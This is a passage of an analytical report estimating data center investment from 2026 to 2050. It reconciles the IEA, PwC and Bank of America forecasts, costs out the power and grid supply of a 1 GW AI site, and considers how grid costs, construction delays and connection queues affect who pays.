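| PwC's additional spending in those years | $0.75 trillion |
| PwC's spending from 2031 to 2050 | $26.85 trillion |
| PwC's total for 2026 to 2050 | $31.6 trillion |

Both figures include the first five years, so adding them would count those years twice. The IEA's $4 trillion covers nothing after 2030, so the gap of about $28 trillion does not mean the two figures disagree.

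Extending the IEA's path to 2050 is another way to test whether the two figures are consistent. If spending stayed at $990 billion a year after 2030, the total through 2050 would be about $24 trillion, near the bottom of PwC's range. If it grew by 2.5% a year, the average rate in PwC's baseline after 2030, the total would be about $30 trillion, or about 6% below PwC's figure. The IEA has not published such an extension, but its numbers to 2030 would be a reasonable starting point for PwC's later ones.

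Straight-line interpolation between PwC's annual figures gives $4.75 trillion for 2026 to 2030 and $29.35 trillion for 2031 to 2050. The total, $34.1 trillion, is $2.5 trillion more than PwC's published sum. Assuming constant percentage growth between the same figures lowers the total to $33.5 trillion, which is still too high. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because even if each annual figure were $50 billion lower, the straight line would give about $32.9 trillion and constant percentage growth about $32.2 trillion.

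The most likely explanation is that spending in PwC's model rises slowly in the 2030s and faster in the 2040s. For example, it might reach about $1.28 trillion in 2040 instead of the $1.45 trillion on the straight line. That path adds up to $31.8 trillion, close to the published figure. It also fits PwC's statement that annual spending "accelerates over time", at least after 2030, although growth is faster before then, averaging about 8% a year up to 2030 and 2.5% a year afterward.

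PwC might also have counted something differently in the total than in the annual figures. A later starting year probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because PwC says the total covers 2026 to 2050. The discrepancy is about 8% of the total, far smaller than the differences between PwC's scenarios. It has little effect on the comparison with the IEA, because that comparison depends on the years before 2030.

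### Bank of America's higher forecast

Bank of America's forecast from October 2026 is much harder to reconcile with either sum. EconoTimes reported that the bank expected data center spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028. The first figure is a quarter above PwC's for 2026, and the second is more than twice the $950 billion on PwC's straight line for 2028 and higher than PwC's projection for 2050.

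If spending in 2027 fell halfway between the bank's figures for 2026 and 2028, the three years would total about $4.65 trillion. Spending would then pass the IEA's five-year total during 2028, more than two years before the period ends. The gap is therefore too large for rounding or a different starting year to explain.

Inflation explains very little of the difference. If the bank used current dollars, as market forecasters usually do, two years of 2% inflation would add only about 4% to the 2028 figure. New information is also unlikely to explain a doubling, because PwC published its study just a month earlier.

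A difference in method is a more likely explanation. PwC started from megawatts of capacity, and the IEA probably did too. Bank analysts usually start from company budgets and suppliers' expected sales, which can run ahead of installed capacity. Higher prices, such as those for memory, would also appear in budgets and sales sooner than in construction cost indexes.

At the IEA's cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for a cutting-edge AI site, the bank's figure of $2.1 trillion for 2028 would pay for 42 to 52 GW of new capacity that year. The memory shortage may limit AI servers to about 25 GW a year through 2027, which would cost $1.0 trillion to $1.25 trillion at the same price per kilowatt. Spending $2.1 trillion in 2028 would therefore require a large expansion of memory production after 2027, much higher prices per kilowatt, a broader definition of data center spending, or some combination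 of these.

The bank's forecast fits PwC's upside case more easily than its baseline. If spending reached $2.1 trillion in 2028 and stayed there until 2050, the total from 2026 would be about $51 trillion, slightly above the $50 trillion upper end of PwC's range. Spending would not need to grow after 2028 to reach $50 trillion, but demand and financing would have to support more than $2 trillion of spending every year for over two decades.

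## How much generation and grid does one large AI data center need, and what does it cost?

A 1 GW AI data center costs roughly $40 billion to $50 billion to build. On a well-connected grid, it needs about 1.15 GW of power plants that can run at peak demand, plus a substation and high-voltage lines. If those plants burn gas, the power supply costs about $2 billion to $5 billion, or 4% to 10% of the combined cost of the data center and its power supply. Using solar panels with batteries and backup plants instead can raise that share above 20%. These estimates rest partly on assumed prices. Waiting a year for electricity could cost the owner about $9 billion, which is more than the gas-fired supply costs.

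### From the chips to the site's full load

Developers use "1 GW" both for the computers alone and for the whole site. Here it means the most power the whole site can draw, including cooling.

Most of that power goes to racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A rack from Nvidia's Blackwell generation contains 72 AI chips of 1,000 watts each and draws about 130 kW, according to Spencer and Singh. The chips account for 72 kW, and most of the rest goes to ordinary processors, networking and storage.

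Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more power. Some is also lost when equipment converts the grid's current into the form that chips use. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total site power ÷ power used by the computing equipment

At a PUE of 1.15, a site uses 0.15 watts on cooling, conversion losses and lighting for every watt that reaches the computers. The best hyperscale sites achieve 1.1 to 1.2, so 1.15 is a reasonable value for a new AI site. At that value, a 1,000 MW site has 870 MW for computing, enough for about 6,700 Blackwell racks.

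| PUE of a 1 GW site | Computing | Cooling and losses | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 909 MW | 91 MW | 503,000 |
| 1.15 | 870 MW | 130 MW | 482,000 |
| 1.38, world average in 2025 | 725 MW | 275 MW | 401,000 |
| 1.89, average for companies' own data centers in 2025 | 529 MW | 471 MW | 293,000 |

A lower PUE lets a 1 GW site run more chips on the same power supply. At a PUE of 1.15, the site can run about 80,000 more chips than at the world average. Owners largely determine the ratio when they choose the location and cooling system, and changing it later is difficult and expensive. Climate also affects PUE, which in 2025 averaged 1.30 in the United States and 1.88 in the Middle East.

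Operators usually report PUE as an annual average. Cooling systems work hardest on the hottest days, so a site with an average of 1.15 may have less than 870 MW available for its computers on a summer afternoon.

### Average use and peak use

Data centers rarely run at their full design load because operators install servers in stages, keep spare capacity in case equipment fails, and run workloads that rise and fall. Spencer and Singh cite a finding by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute that hyperscale sites used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity over a year. Smaller sites that rent space to several customers used 57%.

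At 75%, a 1 GW site draws 750 MW on average. Over 8,760 hours, that comes to 6.57 TWh a year.

A data center's load factor is its average power use divided by the highest use it actually reaches, typically 75% to 90%. At those load factors, a site averaging 750 MW would peak between 833 MW and 1,000 MW. If it peaks at 833 MW, the grid holds 167 MW in reserve that the site never uses.

Spencer and Singh's data tables give a much lower average use for hyperscale sites in 2025, 52% of installed capacity. This is probably because installed capacity is the sum of the equipment's rated power, and servers draw less than their rating even when busy. A site with 1 GW of installed capacity by that definition would use 4.6 TWh a year. Two "1 GW" sites can therefore differ by almost a third in electricity use.

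### Firm capacity for the peak

Firm capacity is generating or storage capacity that grid operators can count on when demand is highest. A large grid can provide it cheaply because its many plants seldom fail together and its customers do not all reach peak demand at the same hour. With an assumed reserve of 15%, a peak demand of 1 GW requires 1.15 GW of firm capacity. A region with idle plants may already have enough for at least the first few data centers.

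A site that runs entirely on its own turbines has no such pool. Gas turbines are available for 85% to 95% of the year, while data centers typically aim to have full power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes a year without it. Ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, would all be available at once only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), so the owner has to buy spares.

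The number of spares depends on turbine size. The following table shows the fewest turbines that would keep a constant 1 GW load within the five-minute limit, assuming each is available 95% of the time and they fail independently. The prices per kilowatt come from Spencer and Singh's model of on-site power.

| Turbine size | Turbines | Total capacity | Price per kW | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 28 | 1.4 GW | $2,500 | $3.5 billion |
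| 100 MW | 16 | 1.6 GW | $2,000 | $3.2 billion |
| 200 MW | 10 | 2.0 GW | $1,650 | $3.3 billion |
| 300 MW | 9 | 2.7 GW | $1,450 | $3.9 billion |

Small turbines cost more per kilowatt but need less spare capacity, so total cost varies less with turbine size than cost per kilowatt does. Spencer and Singh estimate that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW or more of installed capacity, in line with the figures for the two smaller turbine sizes. If the turbines were available only 85% of the time, the site would need another 25% to 45% of capacity.

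Assuming that turbines fail independently overstates the plant's reliability, because a break in a shared gas pipeline would stop every turbine at once, including the spares. Protecting against that requires a second fuel stored on site or separate diesel generators.

Turbines also respond too slowly for AI workloads. In one documented case, a block of AI servers went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A jet-derived gas turbine, one of the faster types, can change its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 100 MW unit would take about 29 seconds to supply the extra 24 MW. Batteries and capacitors have to make up the shortfall until the turbine catches up.

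Grid-connected sites also need batteries to keep running during an outage until their backup generators start. Spencer and Singh expect the world's data centers to add more than 100 GW of uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), mostly batteries, by 2030, while total data center capacity grows by about 112 GW. A 1 GW site therefore needs roughly 1 GW of this equipment, which is installed on site and normally included in the data center's own budget.

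### The substation and the lines

A 1 GW supply has to arrive at high voltage because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a line rises with the square of the current. The supply needs about 1,700 amps in each of three conductors at 345,000 volts, but would need more than 1.4 million amps in each at 400 volts, a common level inside data centers.

The site's substation lowers the voltage in steps. One plausible design has three transformers of about 500 MW each, so any two can carry the full load while the third is out of service. The site would also have two incoming lines, each able to carry the whole gigawatt. This redundancy gives the connection more capacity than the site ever uses.

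The grid beyond the substation may also need reinforcement. An extra gigawatt can overload lines and transformers far from the site, and engineers have to study the whole network to find out which ones. Grid costs depend more on location than on the data center itself. A data center beside a strong substation with nearby power plants might need very little reinforcement, while the same one in a congested area might need a new long-distance line.

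### The cost of each part

At Spencer and Singh's $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, a cutting-edge 1 GW site costs $40 billion to $50 billion. They do not say whether the kilowatts cover only the computers or the whole site. If they cover only the computers, which draw 870 MW in this example, the total would fall to $35–43 billion. Some of the largest sites now under construction have budgets of $20 billion to $50 billion.

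The turbine prices in their model work out to $1.45 billion to $2.5 billion per gigawatt of gas capacity. A combined-cycle plant, which also makes electricity from its exhaust heat, burns less fuel but can cost more to build, so this estimate assumes an upper limit of $3 billion per gigawatt. The prices for wind, solar, batteries and grid equipment are round assumptions for the United States in 2025 and 2026.

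| Part | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 1 GW | $40,000 to $50,000 per kW | $40 to $50 billion |
| Gas plants on the grid | 1.15 GW | $1,450 to $3,000 per kW | $1.7 to $3.5 billion |
| Solar panels | 3 GW | $1,000 to $1,500 per kW | $3.0 to $4.5 billion |
| Batteries for solar | 10.5 GWh | $200 to $300 per kWh | $2.1 to $3.2 billion |
| Wind turbines | 1.9 GW | $1,600 to $2,200 per kW | $3.0 to $4.1 billion |
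| Batteries for wind | 4 GWh | $200 to $300 per kWh | $0.8 to $1.2 billion |
| Substation and 50 km of lines | One site | Assumed total | $0.25 to $0.5 billion |
| Grid reinforcement | Depends on location | Assumed total | $0 to $1 billion |

In the solar and wind rows, annual output equals the site's annual use of 6.57 TWh. Solar panels in a sunny place average about 25% of their maximum output over a year, so supplying an average of 750 MW requires 3 GW of panels. The batteries would have to supply 750 MW for about 14 hours between one day's sunshine and the next, or 10.5 GWh. Wind turbines at a good site average about 40% of their maximum, so 1.9 GW is enough. Wind also blows at night, and the example includes only four hours of storage at full load.

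Wind and solar farms can generate as much electricity in a year as the data center uses and still fall short at times. One heavily overcast day would empty the solar farm's batteries, and a calm week would empty the wind farm's. Spencer and Singh report that wind, solar and batteries can meet up to 80% of a data center's demand hour by hour for about the same cost as matching its demand only over the year, but that meeting nearly all of it hour by hour costs more. At 80%, other plants would still have to supply about 1.3 TWh a year, and at times the site's entire peak demand. The wind and solar options below therefore include enough backup gas plants to meet that peak.

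| Power supply | Investment | Share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants with spare capacity, new grid connection | $0.25 to $1.5 billion | 1% to 3% |
| New gas plants on the grid | $1.9 to $5.0 billion | 4% to 10% |
| On-site gas turbines, no grid connection | $3.2 to $3.9 billion | 7% to 8% |
| Wind and batteries, with gas backup on the grid | $5.7 to $10.3 billion | 11% to 19% |
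| Solar and batteries, with gas backup on the grid | $7.0 to $12.6 billion | 13% to 22% |
| New nuclear plants on the grid | $4.9 to $13.0 billion | 10% to 22% |

The combined total adds $45 billion for the data center to the power investment. Every option except the on-site turbines includes the cost of the grid connection and any reinforcement. The nuclear row uses the $4,000 to $10,000 per kilowatt implied by Spencer and Singh's comparison between data centers and nuclear plants, with the same 15% reserve.

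Comparing only capital costs makes gas look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out fuel. With turbines that are 40% efficient and gas at $4 per million British thermal units, roughly the US price in Spencer and Singh's model, fuel for 6.57 TWh would cost about $224 million a year. Over 25 years that is $5.6 billion, more than the plants and the grid connection together. At the 2025 European gas price of about $12, fuel would cost three times as much. Wind and solar cost more upfront but avoid most of this expense.

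We can check these estimates against an average from the same source. In Spencer and Singh's central case, energy accounts for 20% of the $3.9 trillion of data center investment from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion. Dividing that by 112 GW of added capacity gives about $7 billion per gigawatt. This is above the range for gas, partly because it includes backup generators and UPS, which the estimates here count as part of the data center.

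The energy share of the IEA's earlier $3.9 trillion total covers grids and generation for data centers as well as on-site equipment, so that total already includes at least some off-site supply. The $4 trillion published in November is so close to it that it probably does too. If so, adding all off-site power plants and grid investment to the $4 trillion would count some of that spending twice.

### What a year's delay costs

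Power is a small part of a data center's cost, but the rest of the investment earns nothing without it. A data center can be built in one to two years, but a large transformer takes two to three years to arrive, so one late transformer can delay a site that costs hundreds of times as much.

Suppose a $45 billion site is fully built and equipped but has to wait a year for electricity. PwC's baseline puts computing equipment at 70% of capital spending in 2026, which would be $31.5 billion here. If the equipment has a useful life of five years, it loses a fifth of its value, or $6.3 billion, during the wait. The capital tied up in the site costs the owner another $3.15 billion at 7% a year, the rate Spencer and Singh use for on-site power plants.

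$6.3 billion + $3.15 billion = $9.45 billion

This comes to about $26 million a day. The cost rises to $11.0 billion if the useful life is four years and falls to $8.4 billion if it is six. The site would have had to earn these amounts, after running costs, to break even. If customers did not want the computing, the owner would have lost much of this money even with power.

Chips lose value while they sit unused because better ones keep appearing. Over the past decade, computing per watt for leading AI chips has risen by 30% to 40% a year. At that rate, after a one-year delay, the site would open with chips that do 71% to 77% as much computing per watt as the newest ones.

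Electricity costs far less than a delay in opening the site. Large industrial customers in some US states pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour. At that price, 6.57 TWh costs $394 million a year. Tripling the price would add about $790 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the idle year. On-site turbines costing $3.5 billion would be worth their purchase price if they let the site open four and a half months sooner, ignoring their higher running costs.

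An owner can reduce the loss by waiting to buy the chips. If only the buildings and their power and cooling equipment are finished, the idle capital is $13.5 billion, and financing it for a year costs about $0.9 billion. Waiting avoids most of the loss, but the owner may lose a place in the queue for scarce chips and give competitors a year's lead. If half the power is connected on time, the site could run about half of its computers, and the loss would fall to roughly $4.7 billion.

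### The 93 "AI factories"

A typical large AI site is smaller than 1 GW. The 93 large "AI factories" in Morales's headline have a projected capacity of about 50 GW, or an average of about 0.54 GW each.

The IEA defines AI factories as "cutting-edge data centres specifically designed for AI". The definition depends on the building's purpose, so an ordinary data center with some AI servers would not qualify, whatever its size. AI factories also have denser racks and sharper load swings than other data centers, but neither the definition nor these features imply a minimum size, so it is unclear what counts as a "large" one.

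A comparison with an earlier set of sites suggests that the size cutoff for the 93 sites is fairly low. In April 2026, Spencer and Singh examined 21 large AI data centers in the United States with planned capacities from 600 MW to 5 GW. The 93 sites average less than 600 MW, so the longer list must include many smaller projects, unless it measures capacity differently. The sites could also vary widely in size. With the same average, five sites could have 3 GW each while the other 88 averaged only 0.4 GW.

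Not all of the projected capacity is in operation yet. The 21 American sites had tripled in size within 18 months, but their combined built capacity was only a little over 6 GW, or about 0.3 GW each. Nineteen are within 65 km of the center of a city with at least 100,000 people. Many of the finished sites will use far more power than the nearby city does, so the existing local grid will not be enough.

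An average AI factory, scaled down from the 1 GW example, would cost $22 billion to $27 billion, use about 3.5 TWh a year and need about 0.6 GW of firm capacity. New gas plants and a grid connection would cost roughly $1.0 billion to $2.7 billion, and a year without power would cost about $5 billion. The grid estimate is probably a little low, because a 50 km line for 0.5 GW costs nearly as much to build as one for 1 GW.

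## How much power investment does this require worldwide?

Powering the world's new data centers probably requires $750 billion to $800 billion of investment from 2026 to 2030. That is about $155 billion a year, or a little under 5% of the world's annual energy investment. The IEA's estimate for 2025 is $105 billion. Both figures cover power plants, grid upgrades and backup equipment. The IEA includes such spending in its data center totals, so it is very likely already part of the $4 trillion.

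### World energy investment in 2026

The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026*, revised in June, puts energy investment at $3.4 trillion for the year, 5% more than in 2025. About $2.2 trillion goes to renewables, nuclear, grids, storage, low-emissions fuels, efficiency and electrification, and about $1.2 trillion to oil, natural gas and coal. The following breakdown comes from the first edition, published in May, which has the same totals.

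| Type of investment | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power plants | about $950 billion |
| Grids | about $550 billion |
| Batteries for the power sector | over $100 billion |
| Oil, gas and coal supply | about $1,000 billion |
| Low-emissions fuels | about $30 billion |
| Efficiency, electrification and other end uses | nearly $800 billion |
| Total | about $3,400 billion |

The IEA puts investment in electricity supply at $1.6 trillion, and subtracting grids and batteries leaves $950 billion for power plants. Renewables receive $665 billion, or 70% of spending on generation, which also implies a total of $950 billion. Gas-fired plants receive nearly $120 billion and nuclear plants more than $80 billion, leaving about $85 billion, mostly for coal plants. The $1.2 trillion for oil, gas and coal is larger than the fuel supply row because it also includes about $200 billion for plants that burn those fuels.

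If data center spending averages $800 billion a year, as the $4 trillion implies, it exceeds what the world spends on grids and approaches what it spends on power plants. Comparisons with the full $3.4 trillion are less exact because the IEA counts the full cost of a power plant, but only the extra cost of an efficient appliance or motor over an average one.

### The IEA's estimate for data centers

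The IEA reports $565 billion of investment in data centers in 2025, of which $105 billion, or 19%, was energy investment. This energy investment was more than the whole African energy sector received that year. According to the IEA, it covers grid upgrades, power equipment and generation, both on-site and connected to the grid. Only about $21 billion went to power plants, and the other $84 billion went to grids, power equipment, uninterruptible power supplies and backup generators.

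The sum for power plants is small partly because the IEA spreads a plant's cost evenly from the year the owner commits to building it through the year it starts operating. A $1 billion plant approved in 2025 and opened in 2028 therefore adds $250 million to each of those four years. In the United States, customers ordered nearly $14 billion of on-site gas generation for data centers in 2025 and about $10 billion more in the first quarter of 2026. Most of that money will appear in the investment figures for later years.

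One way to extend the 2025 figure to 2030 is to apply the 20% energy share in Spencer and Singh's projection to the $4 trillion, which gives $800 billion.

The other estimate uses the growth in electricity demand. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, which was 17%, or about 70 TWh, more than in 2024. Energy investment of $105 billion comes to $1.5 billion per additional terawatt-hour. At the same rate, another 500 TWh by 2030 would require $750 billion.

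The two results are close, but both use IEA data, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. It does suggest the IEA expects power to cost about as much per unit of growth as it did in 2025. If power plants kept their one-fifth share of the energy investment, they would receive $150 billion to $160 billion over the five years. The recent turbine orders suggest their share will be larger.

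### Why the totals overlap

A gas plant built for a data center belongs to both data center investment and energy investment. Adding the two totals counts it twice.

For 2025, the double counting between energy and data center investment is small. World energy investment was about $3.24 trillion, and adding $565 billion for data centers gives $3.80 trillion. Subtracting all $105 billion of energy investment for data centers lowers the sum to $3.70 trillion. That may subtract too much, because the IEA's energy total may leave out the backup equipment inside data centers. If the power plants were the only overlap, the sum would be $3.78 trillion.

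Adding power investment to the $4 trillion could count up to $800 billion twice. The IEA presented the $4 trillion alongside the $565 billion for 2025, which includes off-site power plants and grid upgrades, so the $4 trillion very likely includes them too.

PwC's total leaves out off-site supply. Removing off-site supply from the IEA's total as well would widen the $0.75 trillion gap between the two forecasts for 2026 to 2030.

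### The grid investment gap

Spending on power generation rose by almost 70% between 2015 and 2025, to $1 trillion a year, while spending on the grids to connect it rose less than half as fast, according to *Global Energy is Shifting*, a summary of the 2025 Outlook by the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal. Annual grid investment now has to rise by about 50% by 2030 from roughly $400 billion, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. That would take it to about $600 billion.

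Much of the increase, at least in dollars, has already happened or is expected in 2026. Grid spending rose by $45 billion in 2025 to nearly $450 billion, so the $400 billion starting point corresponds to 2024. The IEA expects spending to rise another 17% in 2026, which gives about $525 billion, although the summary of the same report gives $550 billion. Depending on which figure is right, between three-fifths and three-quarters of the $200 billion increase would have happened four years early.

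Grid spending is growing faster than the physical grid because transformers, cables and skilled labor have all become more expensive. The IEA attributes part of the recent rise in spending to these higher prices. If they had risen 10% faster than general inflation since the agency set its target, the $550 billion would buy only as much grid as $500 billion did then, and the remaining gap would be $100 billion a year instead of $50 billion. The IEA still considers grid investment too low.

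Spending will probably keep rising after 2030. Across the IEA's scenarios, annual grid investment reaches $715 billion to $935 billion in 2035, about 30% to 70% above its 2026 level. Better use of existing lines could reduce the need for new investment. The agency estimates that digital technologies could defer $1.8 trillion of grid investment through 2050.

Data centers would account for about $19 billion of the $200 billion annual increase in grid spending if each use of electricity caused spending in proportion to its growth in demand. This is a rough estimate, because IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) does not divide the increase among data centers, industry, vehicles and cooling. World electricity use rises from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers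 account for about 9% of that growth.

Data centers' share is probably smaller when measured by peak demand, which determines how much capacity a line needs. In the 2025 Outlook, peak demand rises by 40%, mainly because of cooling, according to IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025*. An extra 500 TWh is an average load of 57 GW, and data centers with a load factor of 75% to 90% would draw 63 to 76 GW at their peak. All new demand averages 616 GW. If its load factor is 50% to 60%, an assumption that allows for cooling, it adds 1,030 to 1,230 GW at the peak. Data centers then account for 5% to 7% of peak growth, or $10 billion to $15 billion of the extra grid spending.

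Both estimates assume that demand growth causes the whole increase. Grid companies also replace old equipment, connect wind and solar farms, and protect lines against storms. European utilities spend an estimated 25% to 40% of their capital budgets on resilience and modernization. If 30% of the worldwide increase went to this work, the $19 billion would fall to about $13 billion.

Data centers' share of demand growth also varies widely by region. The IEA expects them to contribute half of the growth in US electricity demand from 2026 to 2030. In the European Union, demand grows by 300 TWh across a broad range of uses, including data centers. Allocating grid costs in proportion to demand growth would therefore assign data centers half of the increase in the United States, more than five times their share worldwide.

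### Dividing the cost of a shared grid

Most power lines serve many users, and the share of a line's cost attributed to data centers depends on which of several reasonable rules is used to divide it. If a line serves only one data center, its full cost can be attributed to that data center.

Suppose a region spends $1 billion on lines and substations to serve four kinds of new demand. One is a 1 GW data center that uses 750 MW on average, and the other numbers are invented. One rule splits the cost in proportion to growth in annual energy use, and the other in proportion to growth in demand at the hour when the region's total demand is highest.

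| New demand | Energy per year | Demand at the peak hour | Cost by energy growth | Cost by peak growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 6.57 TWh | 1.0 GW | $375 million | $200 million |
| Industry | 6.57 TWh | 1.0 GW | $375 million | $200 million |
| Air conditioning | 2.63 TWh | 2.5 GW | $150 million | $500 million |
| Electric vehicles | 1.75 TWh | 0.5 GW | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total | 17.52 TWh | 5.0 GW | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

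The data center's cost is nearly twice as high under the energy rule because a data center runs day and night, so it uses a lot of energy for each gigawatt of grid capacity. Air conditioners need a lot of capacity, but mostly for a few hours on hot afternoons.

The peak rule fits the engineering better, because the peak determines the size of the lines. The energy rule is also reasonable, because a user who draws power all year benefits more from the grid than one who needs it only in summer. The bill under the peak rule also depends on which peak counts. If a line's peak came on a winter evening, with no air conditioning and the other loads unchanged, the data center would account for 1.0 GW of the 2.5 GW total, and its bill would be $400 million, slightly more than under the energy rule.

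How much of the upgrade's cost the data center causes can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose the upgrade costs $500 million for land, permits and towers, plus $100 million for each gigawatt of capacity. The region would build 4 GW for $900 million without the data center and 5 GW for $1 billion with it, so the data center adds $100 million. If the data center were the only new demand, it would need a 1 GW upgrade costing $600 million.

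Neither figure works as a general rule. If every user paid only the cost it added, the four would pay $500 million together, and nobody would pay for the land, permits and towers. If every user paid what its own separate upgrade would cost, they would pay $2.5 billion for a $1 billion project. Any charge to the data center between $100 million and $600 million is defensible in this example, and the IEA regards the choice as one for policymakers.

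Shared power plants raise the same difficulty. On-site plants for data centers made up 21% of the value of US gas turbine orders in 2025. Grid-connected plants in states with the most data centers or rapid data center growth made up another 43%. Data centers account for about $14 billion of orders if only the on-site plants are counted, and about $43 billion if both groups are. The higher figure is certainly too high, because those states already accounted for most of the country's turbine orders before the AI boom. But some of the grid-connected plants would not exist without data centers, and the order books do not show which ones.

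### How the supply mix changes the bill

In 2030, gas is expected to provide about 60% of the supply in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables about 70% in the European Union. These mixes affect the cost of both building and running the supply.

The following estimates are for a 1 GW site that uses 6.57 TWh a year. They assume that each region builds 1.15 GW of gas or coal plants to meet the peak, and wind or solar farms to supply the rest of the energy, though nuclear, hydropower and other sources actually supply some of that remainder. The estimates for the United States and Europe both use the US gas, wind and solar prices assumed for a single site. The estimate for China uses $700 to $1,000 per kilowatt for coal plants and the IEA's world average of $700 per kilowatt for solar panels.

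| Region | Gas or coal plants | Wind or solar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 60% gas | $1.7 to $3.5 billion | $1.2 to $1.8 billion | $2.9 to $5.3 billion |
| China, 50% coal | $0.8 to $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.9 to $2.2 billion |
| European Union, 70% renewables | $1.7 to $3.5 billion | $2.1 to $3.1 billion | $3.8 to $6.6 billion |

The European supply costs about $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion more to build than the American one because it includes more wind and solar farms and just as much gas capacity. China's total is low mainly because its equipment is cheap, rather than because it uses coal.

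Fuel prices help explain why the mixes differ. Raising the renewable share from 40% to 70% replaces about 2 TWh of gas power a year. At European gas prices, that saves about $200 million a year, and the extra wind and solar farms pay for themselves in roughly five to seven years. At US prices, which are a third as high, the saving is about $67 million a year, and payback takes 13 to 20 years. Financing and maintenance costs would lengthen both periods.

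The fuel mix also determines emissions. Common Dreams' *Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) emphasizes the role of American gas and Chinese coal in the projected increase. Kitson reports the same 70% rise alongside a doubling of electricity use, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%, far too little to offset the growth in demand.

The regional costs give a separate estimate of the worldwide cost. An extra 500 TWh would supply 76 sites of this size. If half were in the United States, 30% in China and 20% in Europe, and all needed new power plants, the plants would cost about $210 billion to $350 billion. Grid connections and reinforcement, at $0.25 billion to $1.5 billion per site, would add $20 billion to $115 billion, for a total of $230 billion to $465 billion.

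The supply mix affects the cost much more at the extremes. The grid work would be the only cost if existing plants could serve every site. Powering every site with solar panels and batteries, with gas backup, would cost $530 billion to $960 billion at US prices.

The middle estimate is well below the $750 billion to $800 billion derived from the IEA's figures, mainly because it leaves out the power equipment inside data centers. Spencer and Singh expect companies to add 112 GW of data center capacity, so that equipment would have to cost between $2.5 billion and $5 billion per gigawatt to close the gap. $5 billion per gigawatt looks high for batteries, diesel generators and switchgear, so power plants and grids probably cost more than the lowest estimates here.

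For power plants alone, the regional estimate is higher than the $150 billion to $160 billion from extending the IEA's 2025 figure. The supply shares cover all the electricity that data centers will use in 2030, including some from existing plants. Using spare capacity at those plants reduces the need for new construction. Companies also paid for some of the plants before 2026 or will pay for them after 2030.

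## Who pays for the power investment, and what happens when it comes late?

Utilities usually pay for grid upgrades and then recover the money from all their customers, so households can pay part of the cost of serving a data center. Special tariffs, power purchase agreements and on-site power plants shift more of the cost to the data center's owner. Studies disagree on whether data centers have raised US household bills so far. In one model of Texas in 2030, data centers add about $16 a month to the bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. When the power comes late, the owner has to wait or build gas turbines on site, but most of those gas projects are still at an early stage.

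### Building times

A data center takes one to three years to build, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). The power lines and gas plants that would supply it usually take longer.

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Data center | 1 to 3 years |
| Wind or solar farm | 1 to 5 years |
| New conductors on an existing line | 3 to 4 years |
| New transmission line in an advanced economy | 4 to 8 years |
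| Gas plant | 5 years or more for the turbine |

The range for transmission lines comes from the IEA's 2025 report on AI, as summarized by NS Energy, a trade publication. *Electricity 2026* gives at least seven years for a new high-voltage line, and 5 to 15 years for new grid infrastructure, including planning and permits. The two reports' figures may have different starting points, so the longer times don't prove that construction has slowed.

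If work on a data center and its transmission line started on the same day, the data center would be ready one to seven years before the line. The IEA estimated in its 2025 report that grid constraints could delay around 20% of planned data center projects.

Gas plants are no quicker, because turbine factories have more orders than they can fill. US buyers ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, according to Spencer and Singh. That was a little over 40% of the world total, which implies about 130 GW worldwide. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, so one year's orders would take them more than two years to fill. They are expanding cautiously after a long period of weak demand. Siemens Energy, for example, plans to increase production from 17 GW a year in 2024 to 30 GW a year by 2028 to 2030.

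Late transmission lines can also make the power supply more expensive. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled how Texas could serve 371 announced data center projects totaling 38.9 GW by 2030. Building power plants and new lines together would cost an average of $4.54 billion a year. Without new lines, the cost would be $16.7 billion a year, and the plan would include about 78 GW of batteries to get around congested parts of the grid. Both figures assume that new gas plants can be built only at existing gas plant sites. If they could also be built beside the data centers, the cost would be about $4.3 billion a year with or without new lines.

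Unmet demand also depends on location. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 GW of data centers in Houston would leave 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet between May and October. Adding the same 5 GW in Childress, a small town in northwest Texas, would leave more than 500 times as much unmet.

### The connection queue

More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA. That total includes wind and solar farms and battery storage as well as large users such as data centers, so it doesn't measure data center demand alone.

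Most of the capacity in the queue is for power supply and storage. Batteries International, a trade magazine, cites IEA figures of at least 1,700 GW for renewable projects and more than 600 GW for batteries. Subtracting both from the total leaves about 200 GW, or 8%, for large users. All three figures are minimums, so the remainder is only a rough estimate.

Even 200 GW is nearly twice the 112 GW of data center capacity that Spencer and Singh expect companies to add by 2030. Some of these requests will never lead to a building, because a developer may apply in several places and build in only one.

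Grid operators could connect many projects before finishing new lines. The IEA estimates that better use of existing grids would make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the advanced-stage projects in the queue. More than half of that would come from non-firm connections, which give users faster access if they let the operator limit their consumption at certain times. The rest would come from technical upgrades, such as sensors that let operators send more power through a line when the weather keeps it cool.

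Spencer and Singh report that today's power systems would have room for all the data center capacity expected through 2035 if data centers could cut their demand for 0.1% to 1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours.

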